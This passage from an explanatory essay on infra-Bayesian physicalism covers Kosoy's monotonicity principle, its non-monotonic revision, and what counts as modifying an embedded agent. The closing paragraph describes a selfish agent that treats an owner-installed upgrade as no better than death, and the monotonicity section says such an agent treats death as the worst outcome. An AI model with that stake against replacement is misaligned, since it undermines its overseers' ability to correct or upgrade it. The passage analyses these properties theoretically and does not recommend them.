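The agent chooses a policy by considering what would happen if $G$ followed it. Someone might run $G$ with invented memories, and an agent that had to allow for this could never trust its memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore restrict the agent's responsibility to what $G$ does after a continuous history, in which the world also ran $G$ on every earlier part and the recorded actions are the ones $G$ chose. Sleep doesn't break continuity, because it adds nothing to the record.

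This restriction excludes a past that somebody wrote from scratch. It doesn't exclude one that the engineer made by cutting C's record short and letting it regrow, because C did run on every earlier part. To a physicalist agent, the true reading and the forged one are both inputs on which the world ran $G$.

The agent's goals must also be defined in terms of programs and their outputs. An agent that wants paperclips must define them within some model of physics and want the world to run computations of that model that contain many paperclips. Kosoy accepts the consequence that the agent values a simulated paperclip as much as any other. The agent can't even prefer a quantum universe that simulates a classical one to a classical universe that simulates a quantum one.

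### The monotonicity principle

In the original theory, an agent can be certain that the world runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because any description of the world might leave out finer detail that runs further programs. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it gains nothing by wanting a program not to run, because in the worst case the program is already running. The agent's losses can therefore never rise when the world runs more programs. This is the monotonicity principle, which Kosoy told Filan was the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

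Suppose the designers of a selfish agent assign a loss of 8 to being in a red room and 5 to not existing. The agent cannot rule out that the world is running it in a red room somewhere, so it treats not existing as a loss of 8 too, and it won't give up anything to avoid the red room. A selfish agent always treats death as the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse. If an agent cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything, even compared with a world full of suffering.

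People don't seem to have preferences like these. One defence of the principle is that people are not perfect physicalists, since evolution didn't require them to be. Another is that nobody can be certain that death is the end, so someone who appears to prefer death to misery may be giving some weight to an afterlife. Neither defence makes the principle attractive for designing an agent that is supposed to care about people.

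*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the step that determines which programs a world runs. Roughly, the new version discards the possibilities in which the world runs more programs than the hypothesis requires. The agent can then be confident that a program isn't running, and can want it not to run.

But the change creates a problem, for example when there is one program with two possible outputs and one possible physical history. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the new version implies that the world definitely does not run the program. If the agent learns that the output is 1, the new version implies that the world definitely does run it. Learning something should only rule out possibilities, but here it brings back one that was already excluded. The old version avoids this because it never excluded anything.

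The theory also lacks results about learning. Kosoy expected simple guarantees to be provable, for example that an agent does nearly as well as if it had known from the start which universe it was in, provided an experiment could reveal this with little loss. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still lists the missing link to learning theory as the biggest gap. It presents the framework as handling embeddedness by default, but notes in a footnote that formal guarantees require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory.

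### After the program changes

Each approach assumes something about the agent, and that assumption determines what happens when a magnet changes C's instruction in cell 1 from "write the opposite" to "copy".

| Approach | What it takes as given | After the magnet's change |
|---|---|---|
| weak simulation embedding | the rules of the agent and of the world | the old agent has stopped, and finding the new one takes a new search |
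| embedded automaton | which cells are inputs, outputs and internal | the same automaton has a new internal state, if the magnet acted through input cells |
| infra-Bayesian physicalism | the agent's source code | the world no longer runs the agent |

The embedded automaton is identified by its cells, so it survives almost anything. Its survival is therefore poor evidence that anything worth calling the same agent is left, since it would also survive if its cells held a program that does nothing.

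Physicalism is stricter, in that Kosoy regards modifying an agent as a special case of destroying it, but many changes don't count as modifications in this sense. $G$ takes the whole history as input, so an agent that behaves differently after learning something is still running $G$. If $G$ is the program that C started with, C is also still running $G$ after it copies cell 6 over its own second instruction, because that program already included the rewrite.

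A faster program with the same outputs seems to count too, as long as the agent's hypotheses link the two programs. If one program outputting "turn" implies that the other does too, the world still depends on $G$'s output. No general method can find all such links, but the agent only has to use the ones it knows.

An upgrade that changes the outputs is harder to accommodate. Orseau and Ring wanted an agent that could foresee its owners installing better software next year. A physicalist agent can foresee this, but a selfish one cares only about histories on which the world runs $G$. It therefore counts a successor that makes better choices as a different agent, and the upgrade as no better than death. An agent that cares about something else can welcome the upgrade, since it doesn't need the successor to be itself.
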